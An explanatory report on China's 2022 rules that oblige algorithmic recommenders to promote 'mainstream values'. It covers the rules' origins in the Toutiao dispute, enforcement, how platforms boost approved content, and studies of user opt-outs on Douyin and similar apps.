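# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions: "Mainstream Values" as a Legal Duty for Recommender Systems

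## What the rules are and how they were made

The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) are Chinese government rules for software that selects, ranks or generates what people see online, or that assigns them work. They took effect on 1 March 2022 and bind any company, or "provider", that uses such software to serve users in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, coordinates their enforcement.

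Providers must uphold a "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向) and spread "positive energy" (正能量), official phrases for content in line with the values and aims of the ruling Communist Party. They must also let users refuse personalization, protect groups such as minors and gig workers, and file some algorithms with the state. Article 6 goes beyond a ban on harmful content by setting out what a company must promote. This makes the Provisions an early case of a government writing a value target for AI, meaning a statement of the values that a system's behaviour should serve. The text does not use the words "artificial intelligence", but Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that platforms' rapid adoption of machine learning created the need for the rules, and that later Chinese rules on AI build on them.

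### What a recommender does, and why the Party objected

A recommender is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. A short-video app needs one because it holds far more clips than anyone could watch. The software records what a user watches, skips, likes and searches for, and often condenses that record into user tags, labels such as "cooking" or "basketball". For each clip it could show next, it estimates how likely the user is to click, buy or watch to the end. It sorts the clips by that estimate, shows the top few, and uses the user's reaction to improve the next estimate. In *Government moves to clean up internet content*, a China Daily report by Zhang and Liu (2018), the journalism professor Zhang Xiaoqiang says apps decide what to push "based on data and their own methods of calculation".

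The Party objected that recommendation algorithms chose what each user saw without an editor. Sheehan traces the conflict to Toutiao, an app that ByteDance (later the maker of TikTok) launched in 2012 and that had become China's most popular news app by 2016. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine Caijing that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with what interested them, did not try to instil "values", and did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the Party's flagship newspaper, answered within weeks that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, under headlines that included "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content".

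In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and a missing news permit. Two days later the app replaced its default social-news channel with one called "New Era", after a Xi Jinping slogan. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned a ByteDance joke and meme app. Zhang apologized and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

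Some of the complaints were about real abuses. Toutiao had carried shady medical advertisements, and an employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users fell, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But Sheehan thinks the main motive was to control what gets pushed to Chinese readers. Since 1949 the Party had largely been able to decide which stories got prominence, and even after non-state media and websites appeared, it could hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao left that decision to an algorithm that followed each reader's interests. Sheehan infers this motive from state media and official actions, since most of the policymaking happened behind closed doors, but it fits what officials later wrote.

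A state that wants approved material to reach people needs influence over how platforms rank content, because deleting posts is not enough. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, argues in China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* that censorship removes content but cannot fill the gap it leaves.

### Five types of algorithm

The scope is much wider than news feeds. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a project at Stanford University, lists five types of algorithm. The law gives no examples, but everyday ones are easy to find:

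- Generation and synthesis: an app that puts a user's face into a film clip, or that drafts a news item.
- Personalized push: a video feed that differs from one user to the next.
- Ranking and selection: a microblog's list of the day's "hot searches".
- Search and filtering: the results a shopping app returns for "running shoes", and the ones it leaves out.
- Dispatch and decision-making: a delivery platform that assigns an order to a rider and sets the time allowed.

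The list ends with "and other such" technologies, which leaves regulators room to add to it. The listed types all provide information to users. The August 2021 draft said "information content", and the drafters later cut "content". The change may be only tidying, though "information" describes a delivery order more naturally than "content" does.

The list in the first draft already included generative algorithms, more than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The worry then was deepfakes. A face-swapping app called Zao had topped Apple's Chinese app store in August 2019 and set off a public argument about privacy and disinformation. The Provisions cover generated material only briefly. A provider that finds synthetic content without a label must add one before passing it on, and nobody may use algorithms to generate fake news. A separate and much more detailed regulation on "deep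 synthesis", the Chinese policy term for AI-generated media, took effect in January 2023.

The rules cover only services within mainland China, so they apply to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, and not to TikTok. Brussee notes that the two apps share most of their source code, and that a company can comply in one market without running the same model in the other.

### From a speech to a regulation

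The Provisions' central phrase, "mainstream values", comes from a speech Xi Jinping gave on 25 January 2019 to the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, at a study session on the future of the media. The full speech, reprinted in *支书参阅* (2019), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University bulletin for student Party secretaries, calls in one line for using mainstream values to steer "algorithms" (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法"). The line appears in a passage about using AI to gather, produce and distribute news, and its stated purpose is to strengthen the guidance of public opinion. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, writing about the same session, explains that "mainstream" in Chinese political language refers to the Party's priorities, not to what most people think.

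The CAC turned the line into draft rules within eight months. On 10 September 2019 it published a draft on managing the "cyberspace ecosystem", according to The Star's *China’s Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* (2019). The South China Morning Post, which first ran the report, quoted the key demand that companies pushing customized information should "build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values" and set up ways for staff to intervene and override. The CAC issued the final version that December. Sheehan considers it a crude first attempt at regulating recommenders. It focused mostly on sorting content into encouraged, discouraged and illegal, and gave users a right to "make selections" without explaining what that meant in practice.

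Meanwhile the CAC was learning how the technology worked. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that links companies, universities and government, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee ran workshops with the big platforms and drafted a pledge in which companies promised to respect users' choices and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 the alliance was offering a certificate for trustworthy news recommenders. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among many matters for legislation over the next five years. Sheehan counts this as a win for the CAC, which had made itself the lead regulator on both.

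The focus had been on content until September 2020, when the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. China then had about six million delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set riders' routes, pay and delivery times, and competition had made those times so short that riders ran red lights and drove against traffic, and some died. The investigation went viral. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate" algorithm instead of "the strictest algorithm", and a month later the draft Provisions included an article on work dispatch.

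The link is unusually well documented for Chinese rule-making, because advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the Renwu article was the impetus. Public anger could evidently shape the text, but workers who organized had a harder time. Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organizer.

The CAC published the draft in its name alone on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the text. The CAC has limited in-house technical expertise and relies on outsiders, and more than a hundred experts may review a single regulation.

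On 17 September, while the comment period was still open, the CAC and eight other bodies signed a broader policy document, published in English by DigiChina as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). It set a goal of building a full system of algorithm governance in about three years, made "positive energy" the general requirement, and called for faster work on algorithm rules and a filing system. The signatories included the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which did not sign the Provisions. The Guiding Opinions state principles and carry no penalties, so their main effect was probably to commit other parts of the bureaucracy to the approach the CAC was already taking.

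The CAC adopted the final text at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021. Its director and the heads of three other agencies signed it on 31 December, and it took effect two months later.

The political line has hardly changed since. At another Politburo study session, on 28 November 2025, Xi again called for shaping cyberspace with "positive voices" and "mainstream values", and wanted platforms to spread positive energy. In the official summary, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi says AI creates new challenges for governing the internet but also supports that work.

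### What changed between draft and final text

The final text has 35 articles, up from 30 in the draft. The largest change was in who enforces the rules. The draft gave supervision to the CAC and its local offices alone. The final version added three regulators: the State Administration for Market Regulation, which is the antitrust authority; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications. The CAC kept overall coordination.

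Three of the new articles put duties on providers. Article 13 requires a permit for online news services and bans algorithmically generated fake news. Article 19 tells providers to meet the needs of older people, including protection from fraud. Article 15 bars them from using algorithms to obstruct rivals or behave as monopolists, and Sheehan thinks the antitrust authority most likely asked for it in return for its signature. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) shows that the draft already prohibited "improper competition" and "self-preferencing", the practice of ranking one's own products first. In the final version, the drafters gave competition its own article but left out the term "self-preferencing".

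The final text also dropped a protection against discriminatory tagging. Article 10 of the draft said that providers "may not set up discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final Article 10 only forbids tags made from unlawful or harmful keywords. A tag that sorts people by home province, for example, would have been open to challenge under the draft. Under the final text, a regulator would need another ground, such as Article 21's ban on unreasonable price differences. Graham Webster, who listed the changes for DigiChina, notes the deletion but gives no reason for it.

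A smaller edit weakened Article 12, which now only encourages providers to vary the content of feeds and make ranking rules easier to understand, instead of requiring it. Another edit gave "socialist core values" more prominence by moving the phrase from the end of the list of aims in Article 1 to near the front.

### Penalties

The Provisions split their duties into two groups, only one of which carries a fine. The English translation prints Article 16 twice in the first list, but the Chinese original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), shows that no article is missing.

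Article 31 covers breaches of Articles 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26. These are mostly duties of management and procedure: internal safety systems, regular checks of algorithms, user tags, fake accounts, notice to users, the opt-out, complaints and filing. If another law or administrative regulation already punishes the breach, its penalty applies. Otherwise, the regulator issues a warning or a notice of criticism and sets a deadline for correction. The regulator orders a temporary halt to information updates and imposes a fine only if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. The fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the maximum was worth roughly 16,000 US dollars when the rules took effect. The halt would surely hurt a large news or video app more than the fine. Article 33 sets the same range of fines for serious cases in which a provider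 obtained its filing by deception.

Article 32 covers breaches of Articles 6, 9 (second paragraph), 11, 13, 15, 18 to 21, 27 and 28 (second paragraph). These include the general value duty in Article 6, the duty in Article 11 to show mainstream content on front pages and trending lists, and the protections for minors, older people, workers and consumers. Article 32 sets no fine, so regulators handle breaches under other laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules.

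The CAC's first plan was different, as a comparison with the draft shows:

| Duty (article in the final text) | Draft, August 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold mainstream values (6) | Other laws | Other laws |
| Show mainstream content on front pages and trending lists (11) | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Other laws |
| Offer an opt-out (17, first paragraph) | Other laws | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
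| Let users delete tags (17, second paragraph) | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Protect minors, workers and consumers (18, 20, 21) | Other laws | Other laws |
| Protect older people (19) | No such article | Other laws |

The front-page duty lost its fine, while the opt-out gained one. The CAC has not explained the switch, but the texts suggest that it reflects gaps in existing law rather than less concern for values. Regulators can check a front page against the 2019 content rules, which already covered trending lists, whereas the opt-out had less existing law behind it. Regulators could also punish a company severely before any of these articles existed, as they did with Toutiao in 2018.

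The penalty for breaching Article 6 or 11 depends on law outside the Provisions, and some of that law is changing. On 3 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reopened public comment on a revision of the Internet Information Service Management Measures, one of the parent regulations that Article 1 cites. The draft, in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would place all internet information services under the guidance of socialist core values, whether or not they use a recommender.

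## Making a recommender promote "mainstream values"

The Provisions do not define the two central phrases of Article 6, "mainstream value orientation" and "positive energy". Article 34 leaves interpretation to the CAC and the three other agencies that issued the Provisions. A company has to consult the older content rules, in force since 1 March 2020, to learn what its recommender should promote.

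### What the two phrases cover

In the 2020 rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China sorts online content into three lists:

| List | Examples | What a platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged (7 kinds) | Xi Jinping's political thought; Party policy; economic and social achievements; "socialist core values"; answers to public concerns that help build consensus | Show it in prominent places |
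| Illegal (11 kinds) | Threats to national security or honour; slander of heroes and martyrs; cults; rumours that disturb order; pornography; defamation | Remove it, keep a record and report it |
| Harmful (9 kinds) | Misleading headlines; hyped gossip and scandal; improper comments on disasters; sexual suggestion; gore; vulgarity | Guard against it everywhere and keep it out of prominent places |

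The list of encouraged content comes closest to defining "mainstream". One sentence of the 2020 rules urges platforms both to uphold a mainstream value orientation and to show the listed material in 13 kinds of prominent places, from a news app's front page to a keyboard app's word suggestions. In 2022 the Provisions made this a duty for providers. All three lists end with a catch-all, and the one for encouraged content covers anything tasteful that praises "truth, goodness and beauty" or promotes unity and stability.

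In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, Wan Xinrong (2024) similarly defines the mainstream value orientation as the dominant one among a society's many values, guided by what "the Party and the people" pursue. Its core is the socialist core values, an official set of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law.

"Positive energy" began as internet slang for anything uplifting. In *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, Lu and Pan (2022) trace its official use to 2013, when Xi and the state began using it to promote patriotism, good conduct and support for official ideology. Many examples have no political content, such as a trending topic they put in this category about a delivery rider who saved six people who had fainted.

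Officials have also used the phrase against people whose tone they disapprove of. In 2021 a state performing-arts association blacklisted more than 80 celebrities in the name of "positive energy", for offences such as swearing too much, according to Alabama Public Radio (2022). In 2025 the CAC campaigned against "negative and pessimistic sentiments". Douyin and the video site Bilibili removed creators associated with "lying flat", the idea of opting out of overwork, while major platforms promoted stories that urged young people to stay optimistic in low-paid jobs. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that the two platforms cited only "content violations", but analysts linked the removals to the campaign.

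### What a provider has to build

The state exercises some of its control before the recommender ranks anything. Under Article 13, a provider may distribute news only from organizations within a range that the state sets, so a compliant recommender chooses among approved news sources.

Article 9 requires providers to keep "feature databases" for spotting illegal and harmful material, and to have rules for what goes into them. These databases typically hold items to match against new uploads, such as keywords or digital fingerprints of known images. Providers must then handle the material they find much as the 2020 rules required.

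Article 10 covers user profiles. Providers may not record keywords from illegal or harmful material as a user's interests, or use them as tags for choosing content. If someone watches ten clips about casinos, the app may not tag that person "gambling" and recommend more. This works for named tags, but many recommenders also describe each user with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from past behaviour. An embedding could still reflect a taste for gambling clips without containing any banned keyword. Article 10 requires providers to manage "user models" in general, but its ban covers only keywords.

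Article 11's duty to promote mainstream content applies to front pages, hot searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. Providers must also set up "manual intervention", which in practice lets staff add, move or remove items by hand.

Article 12 encourages two techniques against repetitive feeds. De-duplication (去重) removes copies of the same item, and "scattering" spaces out similar items so that a user does not get six football clips in a row. DigiChina translates 去重 as "de-weighting", which could lead English readers to think the article recommends demoting certain content.

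None of these articles specifies how much approved content is enough. A voluntary industry standard, the Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (T/ISC 0091-2025), adds some detail. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, drafted it with companies including the short-video platform Kuaishou and the e-commerce group Alibaba. It took effect on 24 December 2025.

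Under the standard, companies are to build "mainstream value orientation" into their recommenders by identifying high-quality, compliant content and recommending it more strongly, and by limiting vulgar, poor and illegal content. Trending lists must be objective and fair in content and order. Yet staff must also check them by hand, and companies should filter out whatever is unsuitable for wide publicity under policy documents. A company can rank the remaining topics objectively, but the filtered list no longer shows what interests users most.

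Companies must also assess whether a recommender's output is "healthy" and "positive", but the standard includes no scale for rating either quality. Its suggested measures for recommenders are breadth of content, match with users' interests, and user satisfaction. A company could do well on all three without promoting any approved items.

### How a boost changes a ranking

The simplest way to recommend something more strongly is to add points to its score. In an invented example, a video app has two places left in a feed and three clips to choose from. It scores each clip by giving 80 percent of the weight to the chance that the user watches to the end and 20 percent to the chance of a like or share, then adds 10 points if the clip comes from an approved outlet.

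| Clip | Watch to end | Like or share | Engagement score | Boost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip about a singer's divorce | 70% | 10% | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Noodle recipe | 60% | 20% | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| State newspaper's clip of a rider rescuing a child | 50% | 25% | 45 | 10 | 55 |

Without the boost, the user sees the gossip and the recipe. The boost moves the rescue clip above the recipe, which drops out of the feed although nobody objected to it. The app also loses some engagement because it has replaced a 52-point clip with a 45-point one. The gossip stays first unless the boost exceeds 13 points. To remove the gossip, the company needs a filter or a penalty as well as a boost. If a filter removes it, the rescue clip comes first and the recipe second.

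### What platforms say they do

On 30 March 2025, the CAC ran a session on mainstream values and algorithms in the southern city of Nanning, where executives described their own systems to more than 300 guests. The fullest account is *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025), written for Guangming Online, a state news site that co-hosted the event with Douyin.

Wang Gaofei, the chief executive of Weibo, China's largest microblog, described something close to the boost in the example. He said that media outlets can label their posts with terms such as "official response", "rumour refuted" or "themed publicity", and that Weibo uses these labels to give original posts extra weight. Because the outlets attach the labels, Weibo's software does not have to recognize positive energy, which is technically hard.

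Wang also said that the number of media-hosted topics among Weibo's top ten hot searches rose 90 percent from the first half of 2024 to the second, and that 96 percent of the year's hot-search topics on social and current affairs came from media outlets. Nobody can tell how much of this the extra weight caused without knowing how the topics would have ranked otherwise. Limits on who may publish news also make the 96 percent figure less striking.

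Kuaishou's co-founder Yang Yuanxi said the company had built a "positive energy" network around mainstream media and government accounts, and had tuned its algorithms to show good content to more people. Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, described a model with more than 100 objectives. Han presented it as a way to fix repetitive feeds, which bore users, and not as a way to promote approved material. A company could add "mainstream value" to such a model as another objective, but Han did not claim that Douyin had.

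### When a trending list fails

On 20 September 2025, less than six months after Nanning, the CAC announced measures against Weibo and Kuaishou, two of the companies that had spoken there, because celebrity gossip and trivia kept appearing high on their trending lists. Its Beijing branch was to summon company representatives, issue warnings and set a deadline for corrections, according to The Standard's *China's internet regulator issues warnings to Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations*. The lifestyle app Xiaohongshu had received a similar penalty on 11 September, and Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser followed on 23 September. That made five companies in a month, according to Caixin's *China's Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025).

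Li (2025) reported in the China Daily article *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* that the CAC relied on the 2020 content rules. Those rules list hyped gossip as harmful, ban it from trending lists, and prescribe the same sequence of summons, warning and deadline. An official could find the breach by opening the app, without access to the algorithm. The CAC complained only that such entries appeared often, so it remains unclear how much gossip is too much.

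The case also shows the limits of Weibo's figures, since media outlets can supply nearly all the current-affairs topics on a list that is still full of celebrities. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that Weibo responded by promising to upgrade its algorithms and highlight topics of public value, while Kuaishou promised more varied topics. The warnings carried no fine, but in February 2026 Kuaishou had to pay 119.1 million yuan (17.1 million US dollars) for reacting too slowly to a flood of pornographic livestreams, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026).

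Article 11 nearly conflicts with Article 14, because a company has to intervene in a trending list to repair it. Article 14 forbids providers to use algorithms to block information, recommend it excessively, manipulate trending lists or search rankings, or control hot searches. The Chinese text seems to ban these interventions only when they serve to influence public opinion or evade supervision. DigiChina's English translation puts an "or" between the interventions and these purposes, which makes the ban seem broader.

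On the narrower reading, a company violates Article 14 by hiding a scandal about itself but complies with Article 11 by promoting a state newspaper's story. But promoting that story also influences public opinion, and influencing public opinion was the stated purpose of Xi's 2019 call to steer algorithms. Neither article distinguishes permitted influence from forbidden influence, so the regulator decides.

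### How a boost can backfire

A recommender learns from whatever it shows, including items a company has pushed into the feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied what happened when a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to get people to go to bed.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and used short clips in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform added a fixed bonus to the clips' scores for a random 10 percent of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this 10 percent with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the second.

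During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. The share of gaming videos in the boosted group's recommendations during the campaign was also higher than in the control group, by 3.9 percent in relative terms, and the share of celebrity entertainment was 1.5 percent higher. The share of current affairs and news was 1.8 percent lower, and that of military content was 1.5 percent lower. Similar or smaller shifts in the same direction lasted through the following eight weeks.

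Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and that the reminder gave it new evidence of their interest, which it used to adjust the rest of the feed. They infer this from the pattern of results and acknowledge that the effects are unusually large for such a small change. But a simple reaction to the clips would not easily explain why the feeds stayed different for weeks.

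The experiment does not test the Provisions, because the clips were sleep reminders rather than Party messages and the platform chose the boost itself. But it points to a risk for any company that promotes approved content in this way. In the invented example, a user who watches the rescue clip to the end might then get more state news, or more footage of accidents. A company that only counts how many approved clips it has shown would not know which.

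### What outsiders have measured

The best outside evidence on Douyin concerns its trending page, the kind of prominent place that Article 11 covers. Lu and Pan recorded the page every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and collected 50,813 videos. Of the videos not about Covid-19, 42.5 percent came from accounts of the Party, the government or official media, 30.8 percent from ordinary users, 14.7 percent from celebrities and 12 percent from other media.

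Only a third of the official accounts' videos were propaganda, even on a broad definition that included routine government announcements. Human-interest stories made up 30 percent and positive-energy stories 8.1 percent. The study shows that official accounts already had a large presence two years before the Provisions took effect, but not what the Provisions changed or how much of that presence came from a boost. ByteDance told the South China Morning Post in 2019 that accounts gain followers through "content quality and user preferences".

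Boosting also has limits if users dislike the boosted content. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, argue that people who see the same state content everywhere will swipe past it or leave. They examined 5.14 million videos from state-linked Douyin accounts and concluded that the state reaches scattered audiences by having tens of thousands of government workers and insiders make varied content. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that local governments' videos focus on everyday virtue and draw more likes, shares and comments than central ones. In the rescue example, a more appealing clip would need a smaller boost or none.

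The personalized feed is much harder to study because every user sees a different one. One method is a "sock-puppet" audit, in which researchers run automated accounts with set interests and record what the app serves them. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots that relied on a language model to judge whether each video matched their assigned interest. When a video matched, the bot rewatched and liked it and followed its creator. No one appears to have published a comparable audit of Douyin's feed. Researchers could use one to count how often new accounts receive state content, but they would still have trouble telling a deliberate boost from ordinary popularity.

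### Should the state choose the values?

The official case starts from the claim that no ranking is neutral. Wan argues that engineers build their own judgments into an algorithm when they choose its training data and design its model, and that companies then use it to pursue profit. On this view, if some values will shape the feed anyway, they should be ones that serve the public. Wan therefore wants platforms to give mainstream content more weight, give it priority in distribution, and show it in pop-ups and at the top of the page.

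The premise is sound. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, business goals determined how much each predicted action counted towards a video's score. The Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) also accepts that algorithms serve platforms' business purposes, as editors always have, but rejects the idea that governments make better editors. It argues that all governments are political, and that a state is not impartial if it forbids companies to manipulate search results but does so itself to manage public opinion. Bias in engagement ranking is a reason for some outside check on platforms, but it does not settle who should decide which values recommenders promote.

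Critics also object that the terms are too vague to follow. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in March 2022, argues that regulators have to rely partly on ethical principles while technology is changing quickly and the law is still developing, and that the Provisions combine these principles with specific rules for areas such as addiction. This is a fair defence of broad wording in general, but a weaker one of "positive energy", because the September 2025 cases show that companies can have the lists in the 2020 rules and still not know where the limit lies.

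Kenji Yamamoto, a Japanese scholar who wrote a commentary on the 2020 rules for a Nihon University journal, observes that in Japan individuals decide whether information is positive or negative, while in China the Party and government decide for them. Wan would answer that the socialist core values are the "greatest common divisor" of what everyone in society believes. That may be true of values as general as honesty or friendship, but it is much harder to believe of Party policy, which is also on the list of encouraged content. Open disagreement might test the claim, but it can itself count as illegal or harmful content.

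Wan and the critics agree that steering algorithms with mainstream values is about political control. Wan writes openly that it means leading how algorithms develop, managing recommendation services, and strengthening the official voice. Wan defends this as a way to free users from the control of capital, whereas critics think it replaces one unaccountable editor with another.

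## Giving users control and protecting vulnerable groups

Articles 16 to 22 of the Provisions require providers to give people some say over the algorithms that rank their feeds, set their prices or assign their work. An outsider can check compliance with several of these duties using only a phone, which is seldom possible for the duty to promote "positive energy".

### From explanation to complaint

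Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use a recommender and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings "in a suitable manner" (DigiChina's translation).

Article 17 requires providers to let users opt out, through either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop immediately. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. These controls do not remove approved content, because the duty to show it on front pages and trending lists does not depend on personalization.

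Under Article 17, if an algorithm has a "major influence" on a user's rights and interests, the provider must explain it and accept any legal liability. The article does not define "major", though closing a seller's account would presumably count. Article 22 requires a convenient complaints channel with a stated procedure and time limit, but the provider sets the limit.

In November 2024 the four agencies behind the Provisions began a three-month enforcement campaign, with a checklist that makes some of these duties more specific. Cai Ming, a lawyer at the Guantao firm, goes through it in a compliance guide. The main items on feeds are:

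- Users can skip the screen that asks them to pick interests.
- The app shows users their interest tags and lets them manage these.
- Users who opt out can still use the app normally.
- The app does not keep showing pop-ups that ask them to switch recommendation back on.
- After a user presses "not interested", similar content appears less often.

The rule on normal use addresses an old problem. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared early-2020 and late-2021 versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps. Many more of the later versions asked for consent to collect data, but users who refused often had to leave the app.

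An inspector can check for forced tags or repeated pop-ups by using the app for a few days. Checking for "less often" requires measurement, and the checklist sets no minimum reduction. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, offers a method that an inspector could use on Douyin. The researchers gave new accounts an interest by searching for a topic and watching 25 videos about it, then recorded the next 200 videos in the feed. They then tracked how the number of videos on the topic changed when an account expressed disinterest and when it stopped doing so. They ran the test five times for each of three topics.

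Deleting tags may achieve less than users expect. Cai distinguishes interest tags, which users pick from a preset list, from profiles that a company infers from behaviour. The checklist's tools for viewing and managing tags apply to interest tags, while Cai treats profiles mainly as a matter for privacy law. A recommender may retain information about an interest after the user deletes its tag, as it may when Article 10 bans a harmful tag.

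### What the platforms disclosed

Douyin opened a "Safety and Trust Center" website on 30 March 2025 that explains how its recommender predicts behaviour. TechNode describes two of the models covered on the site. A "two-tower" model turns what Douyin knows about a user into one set of numbers and each video into another, then favours the videos whose numbers are closest to the user's. A "Wide & Deep" model has one part that memorizes which things often occurred together in past data, such as noodle recipes and dumpling recipes, and another that looks for links between things that rarely or never appeared together.

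Both are standard designs, so users learn more from the disclosure about recommenders in general than about their own feeds. To understand why a gossip clip appeared, a user would need to know which of their actions counted and how heavily. A description of the models also cannot show whether Douyin narrows what people see. Douyin's vice president, Li Liang, denied in January 2025 that its algorithms help to create filter bubbles. According to Guangming Online, its president, Han Shangyou, said in March that Douyin had made it an important goal to eliminate "information cocoons", the usual Chinese term for filter bubbles.

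In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered the major platforms under its supervision to publish the rationale, objectives and workings of their algorithms. The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The regulator collected the disclosures on its WeChat account, which makes them easier to find and compare. Article 16 had required companies to publish such information since March 2022, so the order suggests that they had not disclosed enough.

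### Finding the switch, and living without the feed

The first opt-outs were hard to find. In a China Daily comment, *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, Li Yang (2022) complained that most apps hid the opt-out button deep in their privacy and advertising settings. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, had trouble finding it in several major apps. Xiong's article, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, proposed requiring apps to ask permission before personalizing anything.

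Xiong also found that opting out could leave very little to read. With personalization off, the main feed on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, offered no more than three new items a day. It kept repeating old answers and showed nothing from the site's popular "hot list". Xiong suspected that the company wanted to push users back to personalization. One person's rough count cannot prove a motive, but it shows that a company can switch off personalization as the law requires and still provide a poor feed, so "normal use" needs a definition.

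Some people will miss the personalized version even if nobody sabotages the non-personalized one. An interviewee in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) switched personalization off on Xiaohongshu, used the app much less because its content no longer appealed, and switched personalization back on. After that, the interviewee valued the time that targeted recommendations saved.

Others want to keep the personalized feed but remove something from it. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) quotes Xiaohongshu users who liked having their own "information bubble". Some still saw World Cup posts or contentious discussions after trying to remove them, and one complained that the platform remembered the topic of gender conflict after a single search. After the 2024–25 campaign, a CAC official acknowledged that platforms' new features were not always effective and that recommended content still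 fell short of public expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*.

No company or regulator appears to have published what share of users have opted out on Douyin or any other large Chinese app, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether many people use the option or almost none.

### What experiments on Douyin found

In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Juanjuan Meng, an economist at Peking University, and colleagues gave some Douyin users an incentive to go without the personalized feed for four weeks and others an incentive to stop using the app.

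After the four weeks, the people who had gone without personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a lower opinion of the app. Those who had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or opinion polarization.

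The result suggests that a break from the personalized feed can weaken a habit, but it does not directly test Article 17. In *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao and colleagues, 2022), the registration that matches this study, participants logged out of their accounts instead of using the opt-out. Logging out is more disruptive because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The researchers planned for only 75 people per group, so they could easily have missed a small change in polarization. They also registered the study about four weeks after the treatment ended, which gives less protection against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

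A larger version ran from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025, with 750 planned participants and four more weeks of monitoring. Under the plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), participants again log out, and they receive an extra 10 yuan for each week they comply. The plan also includes a test of whether Douyin's recommendations got worse after the first month. Four weeks without fresh data might make the feed duller, and people might then use it less because of that, not because they had lost the habit. The registry lists no results.

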